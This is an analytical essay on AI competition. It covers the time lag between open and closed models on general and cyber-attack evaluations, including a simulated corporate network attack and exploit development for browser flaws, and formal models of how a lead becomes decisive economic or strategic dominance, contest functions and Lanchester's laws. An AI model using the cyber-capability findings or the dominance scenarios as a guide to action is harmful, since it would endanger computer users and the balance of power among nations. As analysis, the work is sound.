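Public tests may also overstate the performance of open models, whose developers seem to tune them more aggressively to those tests. *How far behind are open models* compares results on public and private tests and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The AI newsletter Interconnects objects that Epoch's index relies on simple, standardised set-ups, whereas developers train their models to work with particular coding tools. That could distort the comparison in either direction.

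Later in the year, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) applied a simpler method to a different index. When Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the model matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December it was still the best open model, so the lag had grown to 93 days because 29 more days had passed. A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model, and then it drops. Two accurate measurements taken a month apart can therefore differ by a month even if neither open nor closed developers have changed pace.

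The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on the same date. Tom's Hardware warned at about this time that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind if new restrictions on chips and distillation took hold. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models of all kinds have been an average of seven months behind American ones since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

Some of the most dangerous abilities may spread at a different rate from general ability. In July 2026 AISI published a comparison of models' skill at attacking computer systems. The Chinese open model GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short tasks as closed models released four months before it. AISI also tested models on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly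 seven months older. AISI had found lags of six to ten months through most of 2025, so the gap seemed to be closing.

Other tests suggest a wider gap. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open model on cyber tasks at its release, but "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models. Moonshot's Kimi K3 surpassed GLM-5.2 soon afterwards. But The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that in a joint British and American evaluation it was far behind the leading American models, which averaged 76% on a test of developing exploits for real flaws in the Chrome browser. By October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cyber lag at six to seven months. Since Epoch and AISI use different tests, the higher figure doesn't establish that the gap had widened again.

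A follower can also be dangerous even when it is months behind. Although better closed models were already available, Epoch AI found that the open model GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on users who had not yet received them, for roughly $1,000 per attack.

### Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

Open models show how soon almost anyone can have a technology, but the leader's closest competitors often have it much sooner. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish "The Last Ones", a cyber evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second. Some accounts place the second result in May, but AISI dates the jump in cyber ability shown by both models to April. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI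 concluded the recent gains were not confined to one family of models.

OpenAI could hardly have studied Mythos Preview and trained a model in response within a few weeks. The two companies had probably been developing the same ability in parallel, using similar methods and a great deal of computing power. When several well-funded groups are doing the same kind of research, the first to succeed may not hold a monopoly for long, even if its methods stay secret.

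But this is a single case, and the simulated network was easier to attack than a well-defended real one because it had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI also warned that its estimate of four to seven months was not a prediction of when open models would match Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5. GLM-5.2 had caught up with models from before the jump in ability to those two, and the next lag could be longer if that jump is harder to reproduce.

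### Equal models, unequal computing power

Two actors with the same model may still differ greatly in how much they can do with it. Suppose one has enough computing power to run a million copies and the other can run a hundred thousand. The first can search ten times as many programs for flaws in a day. A ratio of ten is plausible, since Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. A follower also can't count on renting the computing power it lacks, because demand for running models appears to be growing much faster than the supply of computing power, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

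Cheaper models can make up part of the difference by allowing more attempts. AISI estimated that one long attempt at "The Last Ones" cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Claude. But V4-Pro did not get as far through the network, and more attempts don't help if they all stall at the same step.

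Almost all these measurements concern models that companies have released. OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 in December 2024 and released it about four months later, in April 2025. That delay is as long as the lag between open and closed models that Epoch AI found in 2026. Epoch lists Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician as unreleased and has no Capabilities Index score for it. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached his scores earlier with private models. Release dates partly reflect how long each company chose to wait, and followers have private models too, so the real lag between two companies could be longer or shorter than the public one.

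## When a lead widens instead of closing

A lag of four months, like the one Epoch AI measured between open and closed AI models, may matter a great deal or hardly at all. It depends on how far the leader gets in four months. If capability doubles every d months and the follower is L months behind, the leader is ahead by a factor of

gap = 2^(L/d)

A four-month lag therefore puts the leader ahead by a factor of 2 if capability doubles every four months, a factor of 4 if it doubles every two months, and a factor of 16 if it doubles every month. If the doubling time changes, L/d is the number of doublings the leader completes during the lag. The formula only works for capabilities that can sensibly double, such as the amount of research an AI system completes in a day. It doesn't work for test scores, because a student who scores 90% does not know twice as much as one who scores 45%.

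A leader stays ahead by the same factor as long as the lag and the doubling time don't change. If capability doubles every four months and followers are four months behind, the leader remains twice as capable. Suppose research then speeds up tenfold, so that capability doubles every 12 days. If followers also copy ten times faster, their lag shrinks to 12 days and the leader is still twice as capable. If they copy five times faster, the lag is 24 days, or two doublings, and the leader is four times as capable. If they copy no faster than before, the lag stays at four months, which is now ten doublings, and the leader becomes 1,024 times as capable.

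Some parts of copying would probably speed up, because followers with good AI systems of their own could use them to help copy a rival's product. But engineers who need six months to understand a machine and equip a factory to make it will not do it in 18 days just because the leader is moving faster, and the machine may be obsolete by the time they finish.

### Hoarding ideas

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that gradual AI progress could be enough to produce a decisive strategic advantage. Many people associate such an advantage with a sudden jump, in which one AI system leaves all the others behind within days or weeks. For the sake of argument, Kokotajlo accepted Paul Christiano's forecast that AI would bring something like the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster, with many projects advancing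 together.

He claimed that at several points in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. Modern aircraft would beat aircraft 30 years older until they ran out of ammunition. He guessed that the Germany of 1939 would have had about a 90% chance of defeating all the countries of 1910 combined. If everything went ten times faster than in the Industrial Revolution, 30 years of change would take three years, and if it went a hundred times faster, less than four months.

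These imaginary wars are hard to check, and Kokotajlo acknowledged that no state got 30 years ahead. He thought any great power of 1910 could have taken all of Africa, Asia and South America if the other great powers had not resisted.

An AI project might get further ahead than those states did. A common objection is that it would have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo replied that it would not, provided it kept its own discoveries secret and used everyone else's published ones. Suppose, for illustration, that other people publish 1,000 ideas a year, the leading project discovers 60 and its closest rival discovers 50, and both projects keep theirs secret. The leader makes only about 5% of the discoveries, but after a year it has 1,060 new ideas to work with and its rival has 1,050, and the difference grows by ten every year.

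Leaks and spies would reduce the lead, but he expected them to work at roughly their present speed, because they depend on people in ordinary companies and governments. Britain failed to keep its early industrial machinery secret, but it was trying to seal off a whole economy for decades. An AI company might have to keep its secrets for only a few years and could live on investors' money in the meantime. He also doubted that followers could easily pool their AI research, because he thought it depended on a few gifted people talking face to face. Given progress of this kind, he put the chance that a single project could gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30% or more.

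He confuses a lead in ideas with a lead in time. A project with 100 secret ideas is two years ahead of a rival that gains 50 ideas a year. Once the rival gains 500 a year, the same 100 ideas put the project only about ten weeks ahead. So when research speeds up, the lead in time shrinks unless the leader's number of secret ideas grows just as fast.

If every project kept everything secret, the leader's hoard of ideas would grow that fast and its lead in time would stay the same. But if the leader finds only a tenth of its new ideas itself and gets the rest from what others publish, the published ideas help both projects equally. On simple assumptions, by the time research is ten times faster, the leader's advantage in ideas has grown by only about a quarter, and a lead of three years has shrunk to between four and five months. By his own estimate, the leader would still need to be three years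 ahead to dominate. He later withdrew the argument for this reason, though he still thought a short lead could be decisive when progress is very fast. Hoarding works best for a leader that does much of the world's research itself, or whose rivals publish little.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A leader might also pull ahead by growing faster. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), the research organisation Forethought considered whether the country leading in AI could come to dominate this way without attacking anyone.

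In recent history, economies have grown roughly exponentially, which keeps their relative sizes the same. If the American economy is eight times the size of the British one and both double every 30 years, the ratio will still be eight to one in a century. Forethought expects this to change with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any work a person can, once robots can do physical work as well. A country could then use its output to build more workers, who would produce more output to pay for still more workers. Growth would become superexponential, meaning that the growth rate would keep rising. Forethought concedes that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth very much.

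It illustrates the idea with a hyperbolic equation:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is an economy's output at the start, t is the number of years since then, and k is a constant. Under this equation, an economy's growth rate at any moment is k times its output, so a country with twice the output grows twice as fast. Suppose k is 0.02, the leader starts with an output of 2 and the follower starts with 1. The leader initially grows at 4% a year and the follower at 2%.

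| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 67% |
| 10 | 3.3 | 1.3 | 73% |
| 20 | 10 | 1.7 | 86% |
| 24 | 50 | 1.9 | 96% |
| 24.9 | 500 | 2.0 | 99.6% |

In year 25 the leader's output would become infinite, so the equation can describe real growth only for a limited time. That same year, the follower reaches an output of 2, where the leader began. The follower reaches every level of output 25 years after the leader, but the gap in output grows without limit because the leader's output grows by more and more over those 25 years.

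This example assumes that the two countries are isolated from each other. When countries trade, they share in one another's growth, so the size of the whole trading bloc matters. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it stopped trading with other countries and they traded among themselves, they would outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest.

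Forethought thinks the United States might come to produce more than half of world output by leading in AI. Britain's share rose eightfold, from 1% to 8%, between 1500 and 1900, and a similar rise would take the American share to about 70%. The comparison is loose. Britain's rise took four centuries, and Forethought multiplies the ratio of American output to everyone else's because a 25% share can't rise eightfold. An alliance could pass half more easily. By Forethought's rounded figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia already produce about 50.5% of world output. But the bloc would fall below half if even Australia left, so every member would have bargaining power.

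No country can make everything it needs. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that produce the most advanced chips, and if the United States stopped trading, it would have to rediscover what ASML knows. Forethought doesn't think this would stop a determined leader. If ending trade cut every country's output to a third, a country with more than half of the total would still have more than half. If its economy could double in a year or even a week, it would soon make up the loss. It could also withdraw from trade gradually. This reasoning assumes that both sides lose equally. A leader strong in AI but weak in chipmaking equipment might lose much more than its suppliers, and its share could fall below half.

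Forethought considers diffusion a more serious obstacle. Japan and China grew faster than the United States for decades by adopting technologies that already existed. To outgrow the world, a leader would have to stop its own companies from selling products that rivals could study. Each company would want to make the sale, because it would keep the profit while the whole country shared the loss of relative position. AI would also be most valuable when combined with workers, factories and raw materials, most of which are outside any one country. If American AI systems taught German workers to build robots in German factories, those robots and the next generation they built would be in Germany.

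Forethought concludes that the leader could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a concerted effort to keep technology from spreading. A small group that had seized power in a coup might make that effort, or an alliance might do so by extending existing export controls on AI chips. Forethought is least sure about this part of its argument, because it does not know how fast technology would spread after AGI or how hard a government would try to stop it.

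Members of a winning alliance would also have reason to worry about one another. If 51 people out of 100 can form a bloc and leave the other 49 behind, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresee this may prefer not to form the first bloc. Forethought answers that a shared ideology could hold an alliance together, and that a single country's government could stop part of its economy from breaking away. The point about governments is stronger, since alliances can split, as the one that won the Second World War did within a few years of defeating its common enemy.

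A country that had outgrown all the others might still lose its lead, because its growth would slow as it approached the limits of what technology can do, and the others would catch up. Forethought suggests that it could make its lead permanent by claiming resources that nobody yet owns, above all solar energy in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth. If countries claimed these resources in proportion to their economies, one with 90% of world output would get 90% of them. It could increase its share only if early claimants could shut out later ones, and Forethought leaves open whether that is possible.

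A single company would have to grow much more. Forethought imagined one with a temporary monopoly on advanced AI and $1 trillion worth of machines, factories and other physical capital, compared with about $400 trillion in the rest of the world. To overtake the rest in nine months, the company would have to double its capital every month. Forethought expected a doubling to take about a year soon after AGI arrived, and at that rate the company would need almost nine years. It later judged the scenario more plausible because the company's AI might first have improved itself far beyond AGI.

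### RAND's model

The hyperbolic curves leave out diffusion, so the lead is bound to widen. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) built a model in which a lead can either widen or close.

Sytsma uses "decisive economic advantage" to mean a regime in which economic feedback widens a lead by itself until, barring a large shock, the follower can do nothing to restore the balance soon enough to matter. A head start is only an early, temporary lead, but even a small one can become a decisive economic advantage if the feedback is strong enough. A decisive strategic advantage could bring a decisive economic one with it, but the economic kind can arise without the strategic kind.

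Sytsma compares a leading economy with a following one by tracking three gaps. Δx is the gap in the quality of their technology, Δz is the gap in deployment (how widely they have put AI to work), and Δh is the gap in the hardware available to run it. Each gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two sides. A gap of 0 therefore means that they are equal, and a gap of 0.69 means that the leader has twice as much. The gaps change at these rates:

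change in Δx per year = φ + λxΔx + β·min(Δz, Δh)

change in Δz per year = ξ + ρΔx + λzΔz − τ·max(Δz − Δh, 0)

change in Δh per year = ψ + μΔy + λhΔh

The terms φ, ξ and ψ are the leader's head start, which lasts between three months and two years and then fades. Each λ is the effect of a gap on its own growth. If λx is −0.14, copying and other catching up halve the technology gap in about five years. If λx is positive, the gap adds to its own growth, because the leader's AI helps it develop better AI faster than the follower can catch up.

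The cross-feedbacks β and ρ link technology and deployment. The leader learns from using its AI at scale, which improves the technology (β), and better technology encourages wider use (ρ). The τ term limits deployment when the leader lacks the hardware to run all the AI it wants to use. Δy is the gap in income, and μ is the rate at which the leader turns its higher income into more hardware.

Suppose the head start is over and hardware is plentiful. If λx and λz are both negative, either gap would close if the other did not exist. The lead nevertheless widens when

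βρ > λxλz

The lead widens when βρ, the strength with which technology and deployment reinforce each other, is greater than λxλz, the strength of catching up. Suppose λx and λz are both −0.2, so that λxλz is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.15, βρ is 0.0225 and the lead closes, but if both are 0.25, βρ is 0.0625 and the lead widens.

This small change in the feedback makes a large difference over time. If the leader begins with technology twice as good and deployment twice as wide, and investment responds quickly to productivity, the leader's income starts at four times the follower's. With cross-feedbacks of 0.15, both gaps shrink by about 5% a year, and after 20 years the leader's income is about 1.7 times the follower's. With cross-feedbacks of 0.25, both gaps grow by about 5% a year, and the income ratio reaches about 43 over the same period. Slower investment would delay the growth of the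 income gap but not prevent it.

When the condition for widening holds, equality between two economies is unstable. They would stay equal if they were exactly equal, but if either gained even a slight lead, that lead would grow. Equal rivals therefore could not rely on economic competition to keep them equal.

A shortage of chips or electricity does not necessarily help the follower either. When hardware limits deployment, the leader can learn only from the AI it has the hardware to run, and the lead widens if

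βμ > λx(λh + μ)

With λx and λh at −0.2 and μ at 0.1, the right side is 0.02. If β is 0.15, the left side is 0.015 and the lead closes. If β is 0.25, the left side is 0.025 and the lead widens, because the leader spends its extra income on hardware, learns from using it, and earns still more. But 0.1 is the top of the range Sytsma uses for μ in the main simulations, and it means spending 10% of national income on AI infrastructure each year, a wartime level of effort. If μ were 0.05, a β of 0.25 would no longer be enough to widen the lead.

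### Four thousand simulated races

Nobody knows the true values of these quantities, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The lead closed in about 20% of them. In about half, the leader's income reached a hundred times the follower's within 20 years. In the rest, the lead also widened, but so slowly that after 20 years the leader was only about 30% richer on average. By Sytsma's definition, these leaders also had a decisive economic advantage, though few people would call a 30% lead decisive. Longer head starts made hundredfold gaps more common but hardly changed how often the lead closed.

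Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 (96%) had self-reinforcing technology, with λx above zero. Of the other 82, 80 were caused mainly by reinvestment in hardware and two by the loop between technology and deployment alone. A hundredfold gap took about ten years to develop on average with self-reinforcing technology, and longer without it.

Sytsma then tested whether the follower could prevent these gaps by acting only after the leader's income was already five times its own. Under denial, the follower restricts the leader's access to advanced computing and slows its construction of new hardware. Under containment, it discourages other countries from using the leader's AI. The table gives the percentage of hundredfold gaps that each policy prevented.

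| Policy | Strength | With self-reinforcing technology | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial | Weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Denial | Medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Denial | Strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Containment | Weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| Containment | Medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| Containment | Strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

When strong denial failed to prevent the hundredfold gap in self-reinforcing technology, it delayed the gap by only 1.3 years on average. Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. The evidence for this is best where technology is self-reinforcing, since strong denial averted about a quarter of those gaps if it began early. In the other runs, strong denial worked about equally well across a range of early starting points, but far better than weak denial.

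### How far the results follow from the assumptions

These percentages are not probabilities that something will happen. Sytsma drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so it was positive in 62.5% of draws. Since λz was always negative, a positive λx makes λxλz negative. βρ must then be greater than λxλz, so these runs satisfy the condition trivially, as Sytsma notes. In most runs, therefore, the value drawn for λx guaranteed before the simulation began that the lead would widen.

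Based on a rough estimate from Sytsma's counts, the lead closed in about 56% of the remaining 1,500 or so runs and reached a hundredfold gap in only about 5%. Among runs with a positive λx, 78% reached a hundredfold gap. The 5% figure is more relevant for someone who believes that followers will always catch up faster than AI can improve itself, and the 78% figure for someone who believes the opposite. The overall figure of about half is an average of the two, weighted by the range Sytsma chose.

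The upper end of that range has no historical precedent. Sytsma begins with an estimate that progress in AI software is equivalent to doubling computing power every six months, a growth rate of about 1.4 a year in logarithms. If automating AI research made this progress four times as fast, it would add three times 1.4. Sytsma then assumes that half of software progress counts towards the quality of an economy's technology and that a quarter of the leader's speed-up survives copying, which gives

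0.5 × 0.25 × 3 × 1.4 ≈ 0.53

and rounds this down to 0.50. If only a tenth of the speed-up survived copying, the upper limit would be 0.21, and λx would be positive in about 41% of draws. Yet how much of a lead survives copying is exactly what people disagree about.

There is even less evidence about the cross-feedbacks, so Sytsma drew β and ρ from the whole range between 0 and 1. Their product averages 0.25, whereas λxλz averages about 0.03 when λx is negative. These ranges favour widening, but leads still often closed because hardware held back deployment.

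The equations also allow a gap to grow without limit. If λx is 0.5 and the leader's technology starts out twice as good, it would be more than 4,600 times as good after five years, even without any other feedback. After ten years, the ratio would have 45 digits. Sytsma acknowledges that if followers caught up faster the further they fell behind, the gap would level off at a very large but finite size.

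Denial did badly against self-reinforcing technology partly because Sytsma tested such a small change. Even strong denial lowered λx by only 0.06, for example from 0.30 to 0.24, and the technology gap kept reinforcing itself. A follower that could do more damage to the leader's research, for example by sabotage, might have more success. The 92.8% figure is also less reliable than it looks, because it comes from only about 80 runs.

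The model contains just two blocs, so several followers cannot form an alliance against the leader. The feedback favours whoever is ahead, so if followers pooled their technology and industry and overtook the leader, it would begin to work for them. Apart from flows of capital, Sytsma also leaves out trade, through which the follower might benefit from the leader's AI without developing its own. The model assumes that the leader never loses control of its AI and that the AI can replace human labour perfectly. If the AI could not fully replace labour, Sytsma finds, the feedback would be weaker while people still did much of the work, but a decisive economic advantage would remain possible.

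Sytsma also leaves out force, and does not claim that a decisive economic advantage would let the leader coerce anyone. A country with a hundred times its rival's income could buy a hundred times as many weapons, but might still give way if the rival had a few weapons that the richer country could not stop.

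## How differences in strength become differences in outcome

How much a stronger side gains from its lead depends on the kind of contest. Someone who buys twice as many lottery tickets as a rival is twice as likely to win, but at an auction the highest bidder takes the whole lot, even with a lead of only a dollar. Economists model this with a contest success function, a formula that converts rivals' efforts into their chances of winning or their shares of the prize. It specifies whether a lead of one unit brings a slight advantage or everything, which Hobbes's subtraction left open.

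### The ratio form

The economist Gordon Tullock proposed a widely used formula while studying how people compete for favours from governments. If two rivals put in efforts C₁ and C₂, the first one's chance of winning is

p₁ = C₁^m / (C₁^m + C₂^m)

The exponent m, the contest's decisiveness, measures how much an advantage in effort improves a side's odds of winning. A side with twice its rival's effort has odds of 2^m to 1. The table gives the stronger side's chance of winning.

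| Decisiveness | 10% more effort | Twice the effort | Ten times the effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 51% | 59% | 76% |
| 1 | 52% | 67% | 91% |
| 2 | 55% | 80% | 99% |
| 8 | 68% | 99.6% | almost 100% |

A follower that makes half the leader's effort wins about four times in ten at a decisiveness of 0.5, and once in 257 times at a decisiveness of 8. If decisiveness were infinite, the side with more effort would always win, however small its lead.

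When a leader faces several rivals, high decisiveness helps it if they compete separately but hurts it if they pool their efforts and together exceed its own. Each competitor's chance of winning is its effort raised to the power m, the decisiveness of the contest, divided by the sum of all competitors' efforts raised to that power. Suppose a leader makes an effort of 2 against ten separate followers who each make an effort of 1. The leader wins 17% of the time if decisiveness is 1 and 96% of the time if it is 8. If the followers pool their efforts, the leader's chance is still 17% at a decisiveness of 1, but at 8 it falls to less than one in 390,000.

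### The difference form

The economist Jack Hirshleifer (1989) pointed out in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* that the ratio form has some odd consequences. A side that makes no effort loses everything if its opponent makes any. Peace is also impossible in this model, because if neither side arms and they split the prize, either can take all of it by arming very slightly. Yet some countries do live in peace, and those that surrender may keep something, since it takes the victor time and money to find the spoils and carry them off.

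Hirshleifer therefore proposed a second formula, which depends on the difference between the two efforts:

p₁ = 1 / (1 + e^(k(C₂ − C₁)))

In the difference form, k plays the same role as m in the ratio form. With m at 1, the ratio form gives the stronger side a 67% chance of winning when the strengths are 20 and 10, but barely more than half when they are 1,010 and 1,000. With k at 0.04, the difference form gives it a 60% chance in both contests, because the gap is 10 in both.

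With this formula, peace can last. If neither side is armed, the prize is worth 100 to each, and k is 0.04, a side would gain at most one unit of the prize for each unit it spent on arms, so neither has a reason to start arming. One side may also submit. If the prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other, the first spends about 66, and the second does best to spend nothing and keep about 7% of the prize.

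Hirshleifer expected the ratio form to fit conflicts on open ground, where both sides are fully informed and their weapons keep working. The difference form suits conflicts in which the weaker side has places to hide, information is poor, and the victor may get tired or distracted. A technology that finds everyone who hides and keeps working without a break would therefore remove some of the weaker side's protection. *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest*, a later analysis of the difference form, finds that the contest always leads to peace, submission, insurgency or war. The paper identifies advances in weaponry as an important cause of conflict and, less often, of its resolution.

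The side with lower costs does not always do better. *Success in contests* (Levine and Mattozzi, 2021) gives an example in which one contestant's first unit of effort is free, but each further unit costs four-sevenths of the prize. Its rival's first two units cost three-sevenths of the prize each. The first contestant has a lower total cost at every level of effort, but stops at one unit because a second would not be worth the cost. The rival puts in two units and wins for certain. However, if one side's costs are lower by the same proportion at every level of effort, that side always does better, unless neither side finds it worth competing at all.

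### Producing and fighting

These contest models don't specify where the resources for fighting come from. In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, Hirshleifer (1995) considered rivals who must live on the resources they hold. Each divides its resources between producing income and fighting to seize or defend resources. Hirshleifer calls this anarchy, meaning an order that arises without a ruler, not chaos. It can last only if decisiveness is low enough that additional fighting brings strongly diminishing returns, and if each side's income stays above the minimum it needs to survive.

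In a simple version of this model, two sides spend the same fraction of their resources on fighting, and the result of each round determines how they divide the resources for the next. If one side starts with r times as much as the other, it has r^m times as much after one round, where m is the decisiveness. At a decisiveness of 0.5, a four-to-one advantage shrinks to two to one and then to 1.4 to one. At a decisiveness of 2, a 10% advantage grows to 21%, then to 46%, and after five rounds the leader has 21 times as much as its rival. Advantages shrink when decisiveness is below 1 and grow when it is above 1. Equality is therefore unstable above 1, as it can be in Sytsma's model of competing economies, but here the leader pulls ahead by taking resources from the follower.

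Below the line, sides that coexist can still use much of their resources on fighting. If two equal sides each choose the amount of fighting that gives them the highest lasting income, given what the other does, each spends a fraction m/(2 − m) of its resources on it, where m is the decisiveness. This fraction is a third at a decisiveness of 0.5 and two-thirds at 0.8. Suppose all the resources together would yield 100 if nobody fought, and each side needs 20 to survive. At 0.5 each side has an income of 33, which is enough. At 0.8 each has only about 17, so both fail to survive even though neither can conquer the other.

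When anarchy breaks down, Hirshleifer expects it to become either hierarchy or what he calls "amorphy", a condition in which people use up resources as they find them and have nothing fixed to defend. High decisiveness seems more likely to lead to hierarchy, because one side ends up with almost everything.

### Why the poorer side may fight harder

*The Paradox of Power* (Hirshleifer, 1991) argues that poorer or smaller combatants often improve their position relative to richer or larger ones, because they have reason to put a larger share of their resources into fighting. Hirshleifer used this to explain why politics redistributes income from the rich to the poor.

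The lecture notes *Contest Models of War. The Paradox of Power* consider a case where two countries fight over something neither owns. Suppose it is an oilfield worth 100, decisiveness is 1, and the two are equally good at fighting. Each country does best to spend 25, however rich it is. Each then wins half the time and gains 25 on average after paying for the fight. If one country starts with 1,000 and the other with 30, the rich one spends 2.5% of its wealth and the poor one 83%. On average, the rich country ends with 1,025 and the poor one with 55.

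Their gains are no longer equal if the poorer side has less than a quarter of the value of the prize, because it cannot match its rival's spending. A country with 9 would spend all of it, while the rich country would spend 21 and win 70% of the time. The rich country would then gain 49 on average and the poor one 21. Higher decisiveness also hurts the poorer side, because both sides then want to spend more. At a decisiveness of 2, the country with 30 would spend everything and its rival would spend about 44. The poorer country would gain only about 2, while its rival would gain 24. In Hirshleifer's own model, the richer side gains relative to the poorer one only when decisiveness is high enough.

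A lead in technology is harder to offset than a lead in wealth. Suppose the two countries fight over the oilfield again at a decisiveness of 1, but each unit the leader spends is three times as effective as a unit the follower spends. Both do best to spend about 19, and the leader wins three times out of four. The leader gains 56 on average and the follower gains 6. The follower would have to spend three times as much as the leader to have an even chance, and that would cost more than the chance was worth.

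Being good at peaceful work may also be a disadvantage. *Economics of Conflict*, a survey, observes that a party's share can fall as its productivity rises. A more productive party gives up more output for each hour it spends fighting, so it may fight less and lose more of what it produces.

### Lanchester's laws

The British engineer Frederick Lanchester analysed what happens during a battle itself. MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, supposes that R red units and G green units are shooting at each other. Each red unit destroys r green units per unit of time, and each green unit destroys g red ones. The two forces therefore shrink at these rates:

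dR/dt = −gG

dG/dt = −rR

Multiplying the first equation by rR and the second by gG makes the right-hand sides the same, −rgRG. This means that rR² and gG² fall at the same rate, so the difference between them stays constant throughout the battle:

rR² − gG² = constant

This is Lanchester's square law. A force's fighting strength is the effectiveness of its units multiplied by the square of their number. If 100 units fight 80 equally good ones until the smaller force is gone, the number of survivors is

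√(100² − 80²) = √3,600 = 60

The larger force destroys 80 units and loses 40 because it has more units shooting from the start, and its advantage grows as the enemy's fire weakens. Numbers also matter more than quality. A force outnumbered two to one needs units four times as effective to break even, so in MacKay's example a force double the size beats one whose units are three times as good.

The square law assumes that every unit can fire at every enemy unit. If a force of 80 catches a force of 100 split into two groups of 50 and fights them one after the other, the 80 win with about 37 units left. In hand-to-hand combat, where most of a larger force may have to wait its turn, Lanchester thought that strength rises only in proportion to numbers. This linear law also applies to artillery firing blindly into an area, because shells hit fewer targets as the number of targets falls. Under it,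 100 against 80 leaves 20 survivors, the same result as Hobbes's subtraction.

MacKay also describes how a few technologically superior units might do better than the square law predicts. If they face a huge number of weaker opponents, they always have plenty of targets, while the opponents have too few targets to make full use of their numbers. The linear law may better describe at least the early part of such a battle, and under that law effectiveness matters as much as numbers.

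Historical battles give the square law mixed support. *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025) reports a re-examination of the 1945 American invasion of Iwo Jima in which the square law scored 0.994 on a scale where 1 is a perfect fit. But the linear law scored 0.903 and a logarithmic version 0.941, so the battle distinguishes the laws less clearly than the square law's score alone suggests. None of the basic laws fit daily casualties well in the 1943 Battle of Kursk between Germany and the Soviet Union. The rates at which each side inflicted losses seemed to change during the battle, perhaps because of the terrain and changes in tactics.

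MacKay expects the square law to fit historical records poorly, because it assumes constant slaughter without tactics, and armies in that situation don't keep good records. Where good records exist, they probably describe a series of smaller fights. When researchers fit the exponent to the data, it varies widely between battles. MacKay cites an analysis of many battles which implies that strength rises with numbers to the power of only about 0.7. With that exponent, 100 equal units would still beat 80, but only about six would survive, compared with 60 under the square law. *Using the Fractal Attrition Equation to Construct a Metamodel* cites a historical pattern even further from the square law. Attackers who double their numerical advantage tend to suffer about 60% more casualties, whereas Lanchester's equation predicts fewer.

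These findings matter more for how much the winner loses than for who wins. Under all of Lanchester's laws, the larger of two equally effective forces is certain to win, which Hirshleifer treats as the case of infinite decisiveness. But a leader that expects to have 60 units left has much less reason to hesitate than one that expects six, especially if it has other rivals to face afterwards.

### Whether attack is easier than defence

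Attackers and defenders rarely fight on equal terms, because defenders can shelter behind walls and attackers can choose where to strike. The offence-defence balance is how hard it is to take or destroy something compared with protecting it. The political scientist Robert Jervis explained its importance in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978). A security dilemma exists when the steps one state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. According to *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019), Jervis argued that this dilemma gets worse when attack is easy, because states then have more to fear from one another and more reason to attack before a threat grows.

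Critics object that the offense-defense balance has no agreed definition and cannot be measured. In reply, Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, define it as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If an attacker must spend $3 million to defeat a defence that cost $1 million, the balance is three to one. This definition answers the first objection better than the second, because it is hard to know what an attack would cost before somebody tries it. Blagden (2021), in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?*, still treats the existence of a meaningful balance as an open question.

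Making attack easier may not always make states worse off. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* uses a model in which two states decide how much to arm and whether to attack. States do best when defence has a large advantage, because a few weapons are enough to keep the peace. They do worse when attack has a large advantage, because war is likely, although it tends to be short and small. They do worst when neither has a large advantage, because deterring attacks takes many weapons and any wars are large.

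### What happens when both sides grow

Garfinkel and Dafoe object to a single figure such as three to one mainly because it may change when both sides spend more. In their model of an invasion, an attacker can strike at several points along a front. The defender doesn't know which it will choose, so it spreads its forces evenly while the attacker concentrates. To break through at a point, the attacker has to outnumber the defender there by, say, two to one, but only so many troops can usefully crowd into one place.

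Suppose there are ten points, and neither side gains by putting more than one unit at any of them. The two armies are always the same size.

| Size of each army | Force that breaks through |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.2 |
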